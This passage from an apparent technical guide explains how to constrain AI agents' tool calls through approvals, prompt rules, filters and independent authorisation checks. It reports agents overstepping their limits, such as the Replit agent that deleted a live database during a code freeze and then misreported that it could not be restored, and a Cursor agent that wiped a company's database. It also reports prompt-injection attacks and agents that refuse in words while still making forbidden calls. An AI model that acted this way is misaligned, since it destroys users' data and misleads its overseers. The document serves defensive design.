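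One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only ten actions picked out by a model, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Overreach blocked | Share of overreach prompts that people approved | Prompts per person |
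|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Model chose what to ask about | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Wrote rules first | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

Participants who wrote rules had the least protection against overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than participants who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

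It's unclear why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, so a prompt seemed like a formality, but the experiment can't confirm this. The result should also be read with some caution because Yan worked alone, the assistant's actions had no real consequences, and Yan later recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, so not everyone was randomly assigned.

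In the group with the model, the model picked out every case of overreach, but people approved nearly half of them when asked. If an automated reviewer passes the actions it flags to a person, much of the overreach it catches can therefore still be approved. Claude Code's reviewer sends most refusals back to the agent first, so the user sees fewer of them.

People who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, though the two studies used different people and different actions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, had no other work to do and read plain-language descriptions that included the recipient or amount involved. Those conditions are closer to those of a supervisor approving refunds than to those of a programmer in the middle of a project.

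### Plans and batches

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run single actions. People have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach, so the difference doesn't only reflect attention to danger. Still, it shows that people push back when asked about something they understand and care about.

They may also be the only ones who know the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that requests such as "fix this bug" leave out information that no model, however capable, can recover, because the user never wrote it down. A supervisor might know facts that aren't in the chat, such as that a customer has been promised a full refund by telephone or that an order is part of a dispute.

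Wang and colleagues add that the industry has already settled the matter, since none of the 21 systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Anthropic's change of default in August weakens that argument, although users can still write a rule that makes Claude Code always ask them before a chosen kind of action. Anthropic applies these rules before the call reaches the automated reviewer. The support desk could use the same arrangement, with a person reviewing every refund above $100 and automatic checks for the rest.

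Approving a plan conflicts with binding, though. According to the UT Austin slides, approval should cover one exact effect and never a goal, but a plan such as "refund everyone affected by the faulty kettles" doesn't specify the orders or amounts. Approving each refund separately would specify both but bring back the long run of prompts.

A company can avoid this by having the agent prepare all the exact actions first and show them together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed the whole set. The agent can't commit the changes itself. On 112 routine tasks, this system needed fewer interruptions than the usual prompts, with the same success rate. In a separate set of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes because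 they hadn't reached the real files.

The agent could likewise prepare 30 kettle refunds and hold them until the supervisor had read one table of customers, orders and amounts and approved it with a single digest. If the agent then changed an amount or added an order, the digest would no longer match and the whole batch would go back to the supervisor.

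## Content policies in prompts, training and filters

A supervisor who reads a table of 30 kettle refunds sees only the refunds that the model prepared. Content policies are meant to influence which refunds the model prepares, or to catch bad ones by checking their content.

| Form | What goes in | What decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | The company's written rules, plus the rest of the model's input | The agent's own model | A reply or a tool call |
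| Trained priorities and refusals | The same input | The same model, after its developer has adjusted it | A reply, a refusal or a tool call |
| Separate filter | One message, reply or tool call | A second model or a list of patterns | Allow, edit or block |

### Rules in the system prompt

The system prompt is text that the harness places ahead of the customer's messages. For the support agent, it might include "Refund only the order of the customer you are serving." This instruction changes which outputs are likely, but nothing checks the finished tool call against it. AWS's *Agentic security* warns that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next.

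Such rules do change behaviour. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models by giving them simulated tools that held sensitive records and making requests they should have refused. With a plain system prompt, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 31% of runs. Adding an instruction to verify that each action was authorised raised this to 73%, while adding one to use tools freely lowered it to 16%. The verification instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 80% to 95% and the other four models by 17 to 37 percentage points.

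Part of this apparent obedience was inactivity. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs with the plain prompt. A support agent that never uses the refund tool would get a perfect score but be useless. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The scoring was strict, since in most of the simulated workplaces any call to a tool that read data counted as forbidden.

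### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. He had declared a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the restore function worked when he tried it.

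Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. The agent's apology included a line about having panicked, but this was also generated text and is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

Lemkin tried to impose the freeze again, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products. Replit responded in part by automatically separating development databases from production ones. An agent with no connection to the production database can't delete it, even if it misreads an instruction.

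A similar deletion followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database and its backups with one call to the company's cloud provider. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, the founder said that Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules had both failed. The agent used an access token meant for a narrow purpose, but Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the token carried broad permissions and that the provider did not ask for confirmation.

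### Priorities learned in training

A rule in the system prompt competes with the customer's messages and any text the agent retrieves. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) defines as an ordering in which higher-level instructions override conflicting lower-level ones. For the support agent, the company's system prompt would outrank the customer's messages, which would outrank an old support ticket. If the ticket contained an instruction to refund somebody, a model that followed the hierarchy would ignore it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection as a failure of the hierarchy.

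To teach the ordering, *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* had another model rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model in training earned its reward only if it worked out which instruction took priority. Describing the ordering in the prompt is much less effective. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which performance fell sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the ordering helped little.

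Training has limits too. AWS advises developers that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data within one context window, and recommends separating the agent that takes trusted actions from the one that reads untrusted content. Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly may lack a fact that a rule depends on. For example, it can rank the ownership rule above the customer's request but have no information about who owns the order.

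Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, and ran four current models in three harnesses. They deliberately left the unauthorised action possible in the test environment, so only the model's behaviour could prevent it. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Allowing the models more reasoning made almost no difference.

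Zhang and colleagues compared, across 87 pairs of tasks, malicious injections with ordinary pressures from sources such as the user's own instructions, stored memories or workspace files.

| Model | Exceeded instructions under injection | Exceeded instructions under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
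| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

Some agents in the injection runs might have overstepped without any injection, so these figures aren't attack success rates and can't be compared directly with those from Trajectory Labs. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. This is probably too pessimistic for everyday work, because the tasks came from known failures and each added some pressure to overstep.

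### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and mostly test these refusals in chat. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) checked whether refusal carries over to tool calls in eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model the same harmful requests in plain chat, then with tools visible and an instruction to answer in words, and finally with an instruction to carry out the request.

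| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

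Every model refused less often once tools were visible. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools had little effect, so the presence of tools seems to matter more than prompt wording about being an agent. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, about as well as in chat, but a request had to be more harmful before the models refused it.

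Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. When they posed matching requests with tools available, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call across five open-weight models. Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Qwen3 14B fell from 63% to 39% and Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools and the chat versions didn't, so wording may account for some of the difference.

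A model can refuse a request and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. When Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 79% of its refusals came in runs where it also made a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 7%. They judged refusal by the final message, which came after all the calls, so in some runs the model may have looked something up and then declined to share it. Refusing at that point could still protect a customer's records, but it wouldn't reverse a refund.

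In its written reasoning during one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it, then proposed to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It requested four production passwords and keys, and a separate policy layer blocked the requests. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the models without such a layer, where the same calls would have succeeded.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a refusal in the same turn. More training might narrow this gap between what a model says and what it does. In a small pilot, training on text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, carried over to tool use in three combinations of model and training recipe, but the same recipe didn't transfer cleanly to every model. A company therefore can't infer from a model's refusals in chat how it will use a refund tool.

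### Separate filters

A filter runs outside the agent's model, so a customer who talks the model into something still has to get past the filter. Some filters are elaborate, such as Anthropic's automated reviewer of tool calls, while simple ones match patterns. Gupta and colleagues scored tool calls with 20 pattern-matching rules. One type flags a missing approval number, and another flags words such as "bypass". Depending on the model, the rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests. At that rate, a support desk with 1,000 legitimate refunds a day would get 14 to 34 false alarms a day.

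Filters that use a language model can misjudge priorities just as the agent can. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges often preferred a response that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. Those judges were grading answers rather than guarding an agent, so the finding only suggests how a filter might fail.

The filter's position also matters. A filter on the agent's replies can delete a sentence announcing a refund, but by then the payment has gone out. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a policy layer that blocked forbidden calls and also removed personal data from tool results. With a plain system prompt, the layer cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The test can't separate the effect of blocking calls from that of removing data. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the layer as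 without it.

### Content and permission

A filter on the refund call would receive an order number and the figure 60. Neither shows whether the order belongs to the customer or to a stranger, so the filter can't determine whether the refund is permitted.

| | The sender is entitled to do it | The sender isn't entitled to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content** | The agent politely refunds $60 on the customer's own order | The agent politely refunds $60 on a stranger's order |
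| **Harmful content** | A support manager sends a customer an abusive message from the company's account | An intruder sends the same message from the manager's account |

A content policy should catch both messages in the bottom row but gives no grounds for blocking the refund at the top right. An authorisation check should stop everything in the right-hand column, but it would let the manager's abusive message through because the manager is allowed to write to customers.

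Unauthorised acts with harmless content are common in tests. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. The emails are only promotions, but she asked for suggestions. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their instructions in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, 36.6% of the unauthorised behaviour involved no direct harm, so a test for harm alone would have missed it.

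### Fifty tries at 2%

A content policy with a low miss rate can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt to get a stranger's refund succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of another. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

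If the model misses 2% of attempts, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting through at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the company would need a miss rate of about 0.02%. The rate limit on refunds wouldn't slow the attacker down, because an attempt that the model refuses in chat never becomes a refund request. The company would have to limit messages or close the chat after several refusals.

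Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose exactly one of 50 phrasings always works and the rest never do. A customer who picks one at random has a 2% chance of success, even after sending it 50 times, but trying all 50 guarantees success. Cartagena and Teixeira expected repeated runs of the same scenario to be correlated. If they are, the formula, which assumes independence, overstates the chance for someone who just resends a message. It may understate the chance for someone who learns from each refusal. A rule in code that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer produces the same result on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, provided the records are correct.

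### The case for keeping content policies

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes guidance on enforcing permissions from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation: "The model is never the control." They want a rules engine that denies tool calls by default. They also want the system to limit each search to records that the user may see, before anything reaches the model. AWS sells security services, so it has an interest in this advice, but the evidence on refusals and tool calls supports it.

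The guidance still includes content filters, for removing personal data from what the agent sends out. Some of the support desk's work requires a policy that evaluates meaning. A check that receives only an order number and an amount can't detect a reply that insults the customer or promises a replacement the company doesn't sell. It also can't detect a customer's mention of being burned by the kettle, which somebody at the company should hear about quickly.

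Content policies also reduce how many bad requests reach the other checks. The safety instruction in Cartagena and Teixeira's test cut the share of GPT-5.2's runs with a forbidden call from 69% to 27%. Suppose an authorisation check behind the model missed one in 100 of those runs, whether or not the model had the instruction. Out of 1,000 hostile conversations, about seven would end in a forbidden action without the instruction and about three with it.

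A system prompt can also include an instruction to ask before acting. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their instructions 14.0% of the time, against 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning setting and type of task, though this doesn't prove that asking caused it. For the $400 refund, an agent with the $100 rule in its prompt can tell the customer immediately that a supervisor must approve it. Without the rule, the agent might promise the money before the payment check blocks it.

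## How an independent authorisation check works

Besides the order number and amount in the model's tool call, a payment check needs the customer's identity, the permissions the company has given the agent for this chat, and the order's history. Most of the design work goes into getting those facts from sources that the model can't influence.

### From tool call to decision

Suppose the company moves the payments key from the harness to a small refund service that it runs separately. The harness can then request refunds from this service but not issue them itself. The request for the broken $60 kettle goes through six steps.

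1. The refund service rewrites the call in a standard form, with a fixed name, unit and format for each value.
2. It adds the customer's identity, which it gets from the login, and the agent's identity, which it gets from the credentials the harness used to connect.
3. It adds the delegated scope, which is the company's record of what the agent may do in this chat.
4. It reads the order from the company's database.
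5. The policy decision point compares all this with the policy and returns allow or deny.
6. If the answer is allow, the refund service attaches the key and sends the refund to the payments service. If the answer is deny, it sends the harness a refusal with a reason.

The standard form matters because two programs can read the same call differently. If the check reads an amount of 5000 as cents and the payments service reads it as dollars, the check approves $50 and the customer receives $5,000. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer for agents that reduces equivalent calls to identical text before evaluating them. In one example, three versions of an email call differ in field order or in having an empty extra field, and all three produce the same digest.

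After step 4, the request for the kettle looks like this.

| Part of the request | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action, order and amount | Refund, order 51904, $60.00 | The model's tool call |
| Customer | C-208 | The login |
| Agent | Support agent | The harness's credentials |
| Delegated scope | Refunds on C-208's orders until the chat ends | The company's record for this chat |
| State of the order | Owner C-208, paid $60, refunded $0 | The order database |

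Surapani and colleagues use a similar list and add provenance, a record of which messages and documents led to the request. They warn that a check without reliable sources will either refuse too much or depend on facts supplied by the model it is supposed to control.

Amazon's gateway for agents, part of its AgentCore product, also collects facts before it decides. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the gateway first runs an interceptor, which is the company's own code and can add information to the request. The gateway then checks the enriched request against the policy. The refund company could use an interceptor to look up the order's owner.

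The lookup can go wrong. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed or returned stale data, and forbids replacing a failure with a default such as zero. If the order database timed out and the refund service filled in "refunded $0", the agent could refund the same kettle twice.

### The refund policy in pseudocode

The company's whole refund policy fits in a short function.

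```
decide(request, scope, order, approval):
    if  request.agent  == scope.agent
    and request.action == scope.action
    and now < scope.expires
    and order.lookup == "found and current"
    and order.owner  == scope.customer
    and request.amount > 0
    and order.refunded + request.amount <= order.paid
    and (order.refunded + request.amount <= 100
         or approval covers exactly this refund):
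            return ALLOW

    return DENY, the first condition that failed
```

The function allows a refund only if every condition holds. It therefore refuses any case that nobody thought of, and the programmer doesn't have to list everything an attacker might try.

Suppose customer C-208 owns order 51904, for the kettle, and order 48213, for a $400 coffee machine. Order 51940 belongs to somebody else. The agent makes three requests in the same chat.

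| Condition | $60 on order 51904 | $400 on order 48213 | $60 on order 51940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, action and time are within the scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lookup worked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer owns the order | Yes | Yes | No |
| The refund is no more than the price paid | Yes | Yes | Not reached |
| The total is at most $100, or a supervisor approved | Yes | No | Not reached |
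| **Decision** | **Allow** | **Deny: needs a supervisor** | **Deny: not this customer's order** |

The function doesn't read the conversation, so its decision on order 51940 is the same whether the customer lied, a document contained an injected instruction or the model swapped two digits.

The $100 condition applies to the total the company has refunded on the order. If it applied only to the current request, the agent could refund the coffee machine in four payments of $100 and never need a supervisor. With the running total, the first $100 goes through and the second payment fails.

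A plain denial doesn't quite suit the coffee machine refund, because the company may well want to pay it once a supervisor agrees. Faramesh has a third option, defer, which holds the action until a person decides. The refund service could do the same, then run the function again with the approval and a fresh copy of the order.

Companies can write such rules in ordinary code or in a policy language. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, has permit rules and forbid rules. According to tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026), Cedar policies are easier to reason about because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, a forbid rule overrides every permit rule, and the order of the rules has no effect. For example, if a company forbids refunds on orders under fraud investigation, the support team can't override this by adding a permit rule later.

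A ready-made connection between an agent and Cedar may leave out facts that a company's rule needs. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the manual for one agent toolkit, describes a connection that gives Cedar the user as the principal and the tool's name as the action, but uses the same placeholder as the resource for every call. The refund company would have to supply the order's owner some other way before it could write the ownership rule.

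### Credentials that carry the user's permissions

An agent usually connects to other systems under its own account. In an example from Teleport, which sells access-control software, an employee wants read-only access to order data, but Amazon's systems record only that "agent-bot" requested an order. A service that can identify only the agent's account has to give the agent access to everything any of the agent's users might need.

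A delegated credential instead limits the agent to what the current user may do. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a 2026 design for a chat agent that sales and finance staff share. Sales staff should see contracts but not invoices, and finance staff the reverse. Here is what happens when someone in sales asks for a customer's records.

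1. She logs in, and the identity provider issues a signed token that contains her department.
2. AWS's runtime checks the signature, the expiry time and the department before any of the agent's code runs.
3. The agent sends her token to a separate AWS service, which checks it again and returns database credentials that carry her department and last 15 minutes.
4. The agent queries the database with these credentials. AWS's access rules compare the department on the credentials with the department on the records, and refuse the query if they differ.

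The agent's own account cannot access the database and can only request such credentials. An injected instruction to fetch the invoices would therefore fail at step 4. In the older arrangement that AWS wants to replace, the agent can read everything and its code adds a filter to each query, so a single bug in the filter exposes all the records.

Salesforce is an outside service that doesn't use Amazon's permissions, so the agent's platform exchanges the user's login for a token that Salesforce recognises. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules. AWS prefers this on-behalf-of exchange to a service account, which would have broad access, and to a consent screen, which doesn't work when the agent runs in the background.

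The design is weaker for documents. Amazon's document search can't filter by department through its access rules, so the agent's code has to add the filter, an arrangement AWS rejects for the database. AWS acknowledges this weakness and suggests giving each department its own document store when isolation must be strict. The agent's code also handles each user's login token, so if that code were compromised and had kept a finance employee's token, it could probably reuse the token until it expired.

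A user's permissions can also be much broader than the task requires. The employee may ask about one contract, but the credentials give access to every record in the sales section. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in an MCP tool server (MCP is a common protocol for connecting agents to tools), in an earlier Amazon agent service and in a hypothetical workflow between two companies. In all three, the components pass along a credential but no description of the task.

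A credential for customer C-208 would stop the agent from reading another customer's order, but it could not authorise a refund, because customers have no right to issue refunds to themselves. That authority comes from the company, which has to decide on each payment.

### Single-use grants

If the decision point and the payments key are in different services, the service with the key needs proof that the decision point approved the action. A single-use grant provides that proof. It is a short-lived permission for one exact action, and using it destroys it. The supervisor's bound approval for the $400 refund worked similarly, but here software issues a grant for every refund it allows, including the $60 ones that no supervisor sees.

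*From Intent to Execution Grant* specifies how an execution grant should behave. The system first records its decision along with the exact action, the policy version and the evidence. This record doesn't give anyone the power to act, but if the decision was to allow the action, the system can then issue a grant. The grant ends when a service redeems it, somebody revokes it or it expires, and nothing can revive it afterwards.

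The specification also has two levels of policy. An operational policy can add to the conditions in the root policy but can never remove them. The refund company could put the ownership rule in the root policy and let the support team manage the operational policy. The team could then lower the $100 limit to $50 before a holiday sale, but couldn't drop the ownership rule.

Four people at a Chinese security company wrote the paper and built a small version for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 programs tried to redeem the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one program tried to revoke a grant while another redeemed it, and every trial ended in a valid state. These tests used a store in one computer's memory, so they don't show that the guarantee would survive a network failure between two data centres. The paper also doesn't claim that the evidence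 behind a decision is true or that every payment needs a grant.

Faramesh does make the payment depend on the decision. The component that carries out an action rejects any request without a signed token for that exact action. Fatmi tried to bypass this check by calling the tools directly, using a different software library and reusing old tokens. None of the 10,000 attempts with each method succeeded. Fatmi also developed the system, and ran the tests on one computer. The paper reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with these results because, by the paper's definition, any value below 1 means some actions ran without a valid token. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test software.

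Faramesh also ran each action only once when 64 workers sent a million duplicate requests. This prevents a double refund when a harness retries after a lost connection, but it could block a legitimate payment. If a customer returns two $20 mugs from the same order, both refunds have the same order number and amount, and the second looks like a duplicate. The standard form would need an item number to tell them apart.

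### Progent's task-specific policies

The refund policy is short because every chat involves the same kind of task. An office assistant might summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, so nobody can write a policy in advance for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy for each task and uses ordinary code to enforce it.

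A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the support agent, it could contain this rule:

```
allow refund when order in [51904, 48213] and amount <= 100
```

For each call, Progent checks the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and blocks the call if nothing matches. It gives the agent the reason for any block, with an instruction to try something else.

The policy can change during the task. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both Alice's request and the attack arrive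 in the results of tool calls, and the model that updates the policy might treat either as legitimate.

Progent therefore doesn't let that model add permissions by itself. Let *A(P)* be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

meaning that every call *P′* allows was already allowed under *P*. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that breaks this. If the update lowers the refund limit from $100 to $60, no such call exists and the change takes effect. If it raises the limit to $5,000, the solver finds one, such as a refund of $101, and Progent asks for approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

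The May 2026 version of the paper reports results on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted prompt injections. Both the agent and the policy writer ran on GPT-4o.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

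The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

Shi and colleagues report the 1.0% as a worst case, in which the user approves everything. The mathematical guarantee gives no protection in that setting because the user never refuses an expansion. The improvement comes from the model writing narrow policies and the system enforcing them exactly. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person reviewing expansions would see far fewer prompts than one reviewing every call. Newer models resist more injections on their own, so their improvement is smaller. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

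*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool result might lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver addresses the second problem as long as someone actually reviews expansions, but it can't address the first, because a policy that starts too broad never needs to expand.

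This is a serious problem for the support desk because Progent assumes that the user is honest and bases the first policy on the user's request. If a fraudster asks for a refund on order 51940, the model could write a policy that allows it. To prevent this, the company would have to supply the order numbers from its own database or use what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, which people write by hand and a task policy can't override.

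### Six places to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put enforcement in an agent system. The table applies each one to the $60 refund on a stranger's order.

| Where the check runs | What it can use | How the refund could still go through |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | A sub-agent calls the refund tool by another route |
| In the software that coordinates the agent's steps | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents' calls | A second agent runs on different software |
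| In a wrapper around the refund tool | The order number and amount | Nobody passes the customer's identity to the wrapper |
| At a gateway in front of all the tools | The call and the facts in its token | The token identifies only the agent |
| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, programs and network addresses | The payments service is a permitted address |
| In the service that makes the payment | The operation and the credential | The credential covers every order |

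A check near the model has more context but can block fewer calls. The coordinating software may have a record that the customer asked about a kettle and that the order number came from an attached document, but it cannot stop a call that takes another route. The payment service can refuse any call, whatever its route, but it may receive only a valid credential and an amount.

In one of the survey's examples, a user asks a calendar agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A wrapper around the email tool can block outside addresses but can't distinguish this email from one the user requested. A gateway without information about the task has to block all outside email or let this one through. The coordinating software can trace the recipient to the invitation rather than the user. Only the email service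 can reliably stop an agent that bypasses the coordinating software.

Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. The refund service can easily get most of the missing context by looking up the customer and the order itself. It's much harder for the email service to find out why the agent wants to send an email.

### In the loop, at a gateway or in every service

Some engineers want the authorisation check inside the agent's loop of planning, acting and reading results. In *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw*, Windley (2026) modifies the open-source agent OpenClaw to consult Cedar, which runs outside the agent, before every tool call. If Cedar denies a call, the agent receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what might be allowed, then makes a new plan. Windley argues that permissions granted once at the start can't suit an agent that keeps changing its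 approach. His demonstration uses deliberately simple policies and doesn't measure how much the feedback helps. In a follow-up, *Beyond Denial*, the agent finds out what the policy allows before it plans, and Cedar still checks each action.

*Secure Agents*, a developer's post, argues on practical grounds for a check in the harness, which can explain why it refused a call. If a network component blocks the call with a bare error code, the model can treat the refusal as a technical fault. For the $400 refund, an agent given the reason can ask a supervisor, while one that sees only an error might try again.

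Others prefer to put the check in a gateway. Teleport calls Amazon's AgentCore gateway the natural place to enforce identity, because every tool call passes through it before reaching the code that runs the tool. One gateway can also serve agents that different teams built with different software. But Teleport adds that Amazon's gateway doesn't pass the caller's identity on to the tools by default. When Shi and colleagues ran Progent as a proxy, which sits between the agent and its tools much as a gateway does, it couldn't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never reached the proxy.

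In the design that AWS published for sales and finance staff, each downstream service enforces the rules. AWS describes the agent as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". This gives the firmest block, but every service then needs its own policy and a way to identify the user. An outside payments company is unlikely to run its customers' refund rules, so the refund company needs its own service between the agent and the payments company.

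Fatmi argues that gateways fail structurally because they don't make execution depend on authorisation. This is true of a gateway that the agent can bypass, but it doesn't seem true of one that is the only holder of the payments key, since no refund can then happen unless the gateway authorises it.

These positions are more compatible than they sound. The strongest argument for the loop is that the agent should learn why a call failed, but a gateway or service can also send back a reason, as Progent does. Several enforcement points can share one decision point. The harness could query it early, so that before promising a $400 refund, the agent knows a supervisor must approve it. The refund service would query it again before paying, and only this second decision would control the key. Tampering with the harness would defeat the early check but not the later one.

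Detailed reasons can reveal information to an attacker, who may be the user. A fraudster who sees "Not this customer's order" learns that order 51940 exists. The refund service could log the full reason but return the same message to the agent for another customer's order as for an order number that doesn't exist.

### Costs and mistakes

Someone has to write the policy. Open Policy Agent, a rival to Cedar, uses a language called Rego, and according to tianpan.co, a rule that looks simple in English can take a whole working session to express in it. Having a model write the policy saves this effort, but Surapani and colleagues point out a circular problem. If the agent's own model writes its permissions, an attacker who manipulates the model can influence both the agent's actions and the permissions meant to limit them. They suggest showing the user a readable version to approve, or preparing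 templates for common tasks. A support desk could use a template, since its chats are mostly alike.

The check also takes time. According to tianpan.co, Open Policy Agent returns a decision in well under a millisecond. Faramesh's full process, which includes standardising the call and recording the decision, took a median of 2.24 milliseconds and stayed under 9.61 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Those measurements come from a single laptop-class computer, so they exclude network delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate tens to hundreds of milliseconds for checks that consider the task and where each argument came from. At 100 milliseconds each, checks would add 20 seconds to a session with 200 tool calls. This hardly matters for a support chat with one refund, but the owner of a busy coding agent might be tempted to skip some checks or reuse old decisions, and an attacker could exploit either.

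Wrongful denials are harder to measure. Suppose a customer buys the kettle as a present, and the recipient asks for the refund. The ownership rule blocks it, although a human clerk might have found a way to help. If the policy wrongly denied 1% of 1,000 refund requests a day, ten customers a day would need a supervisor. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave this rate out. A company can estimate its own rate by running last month's refunds through the policy before enforcing it and having staff review the denials.

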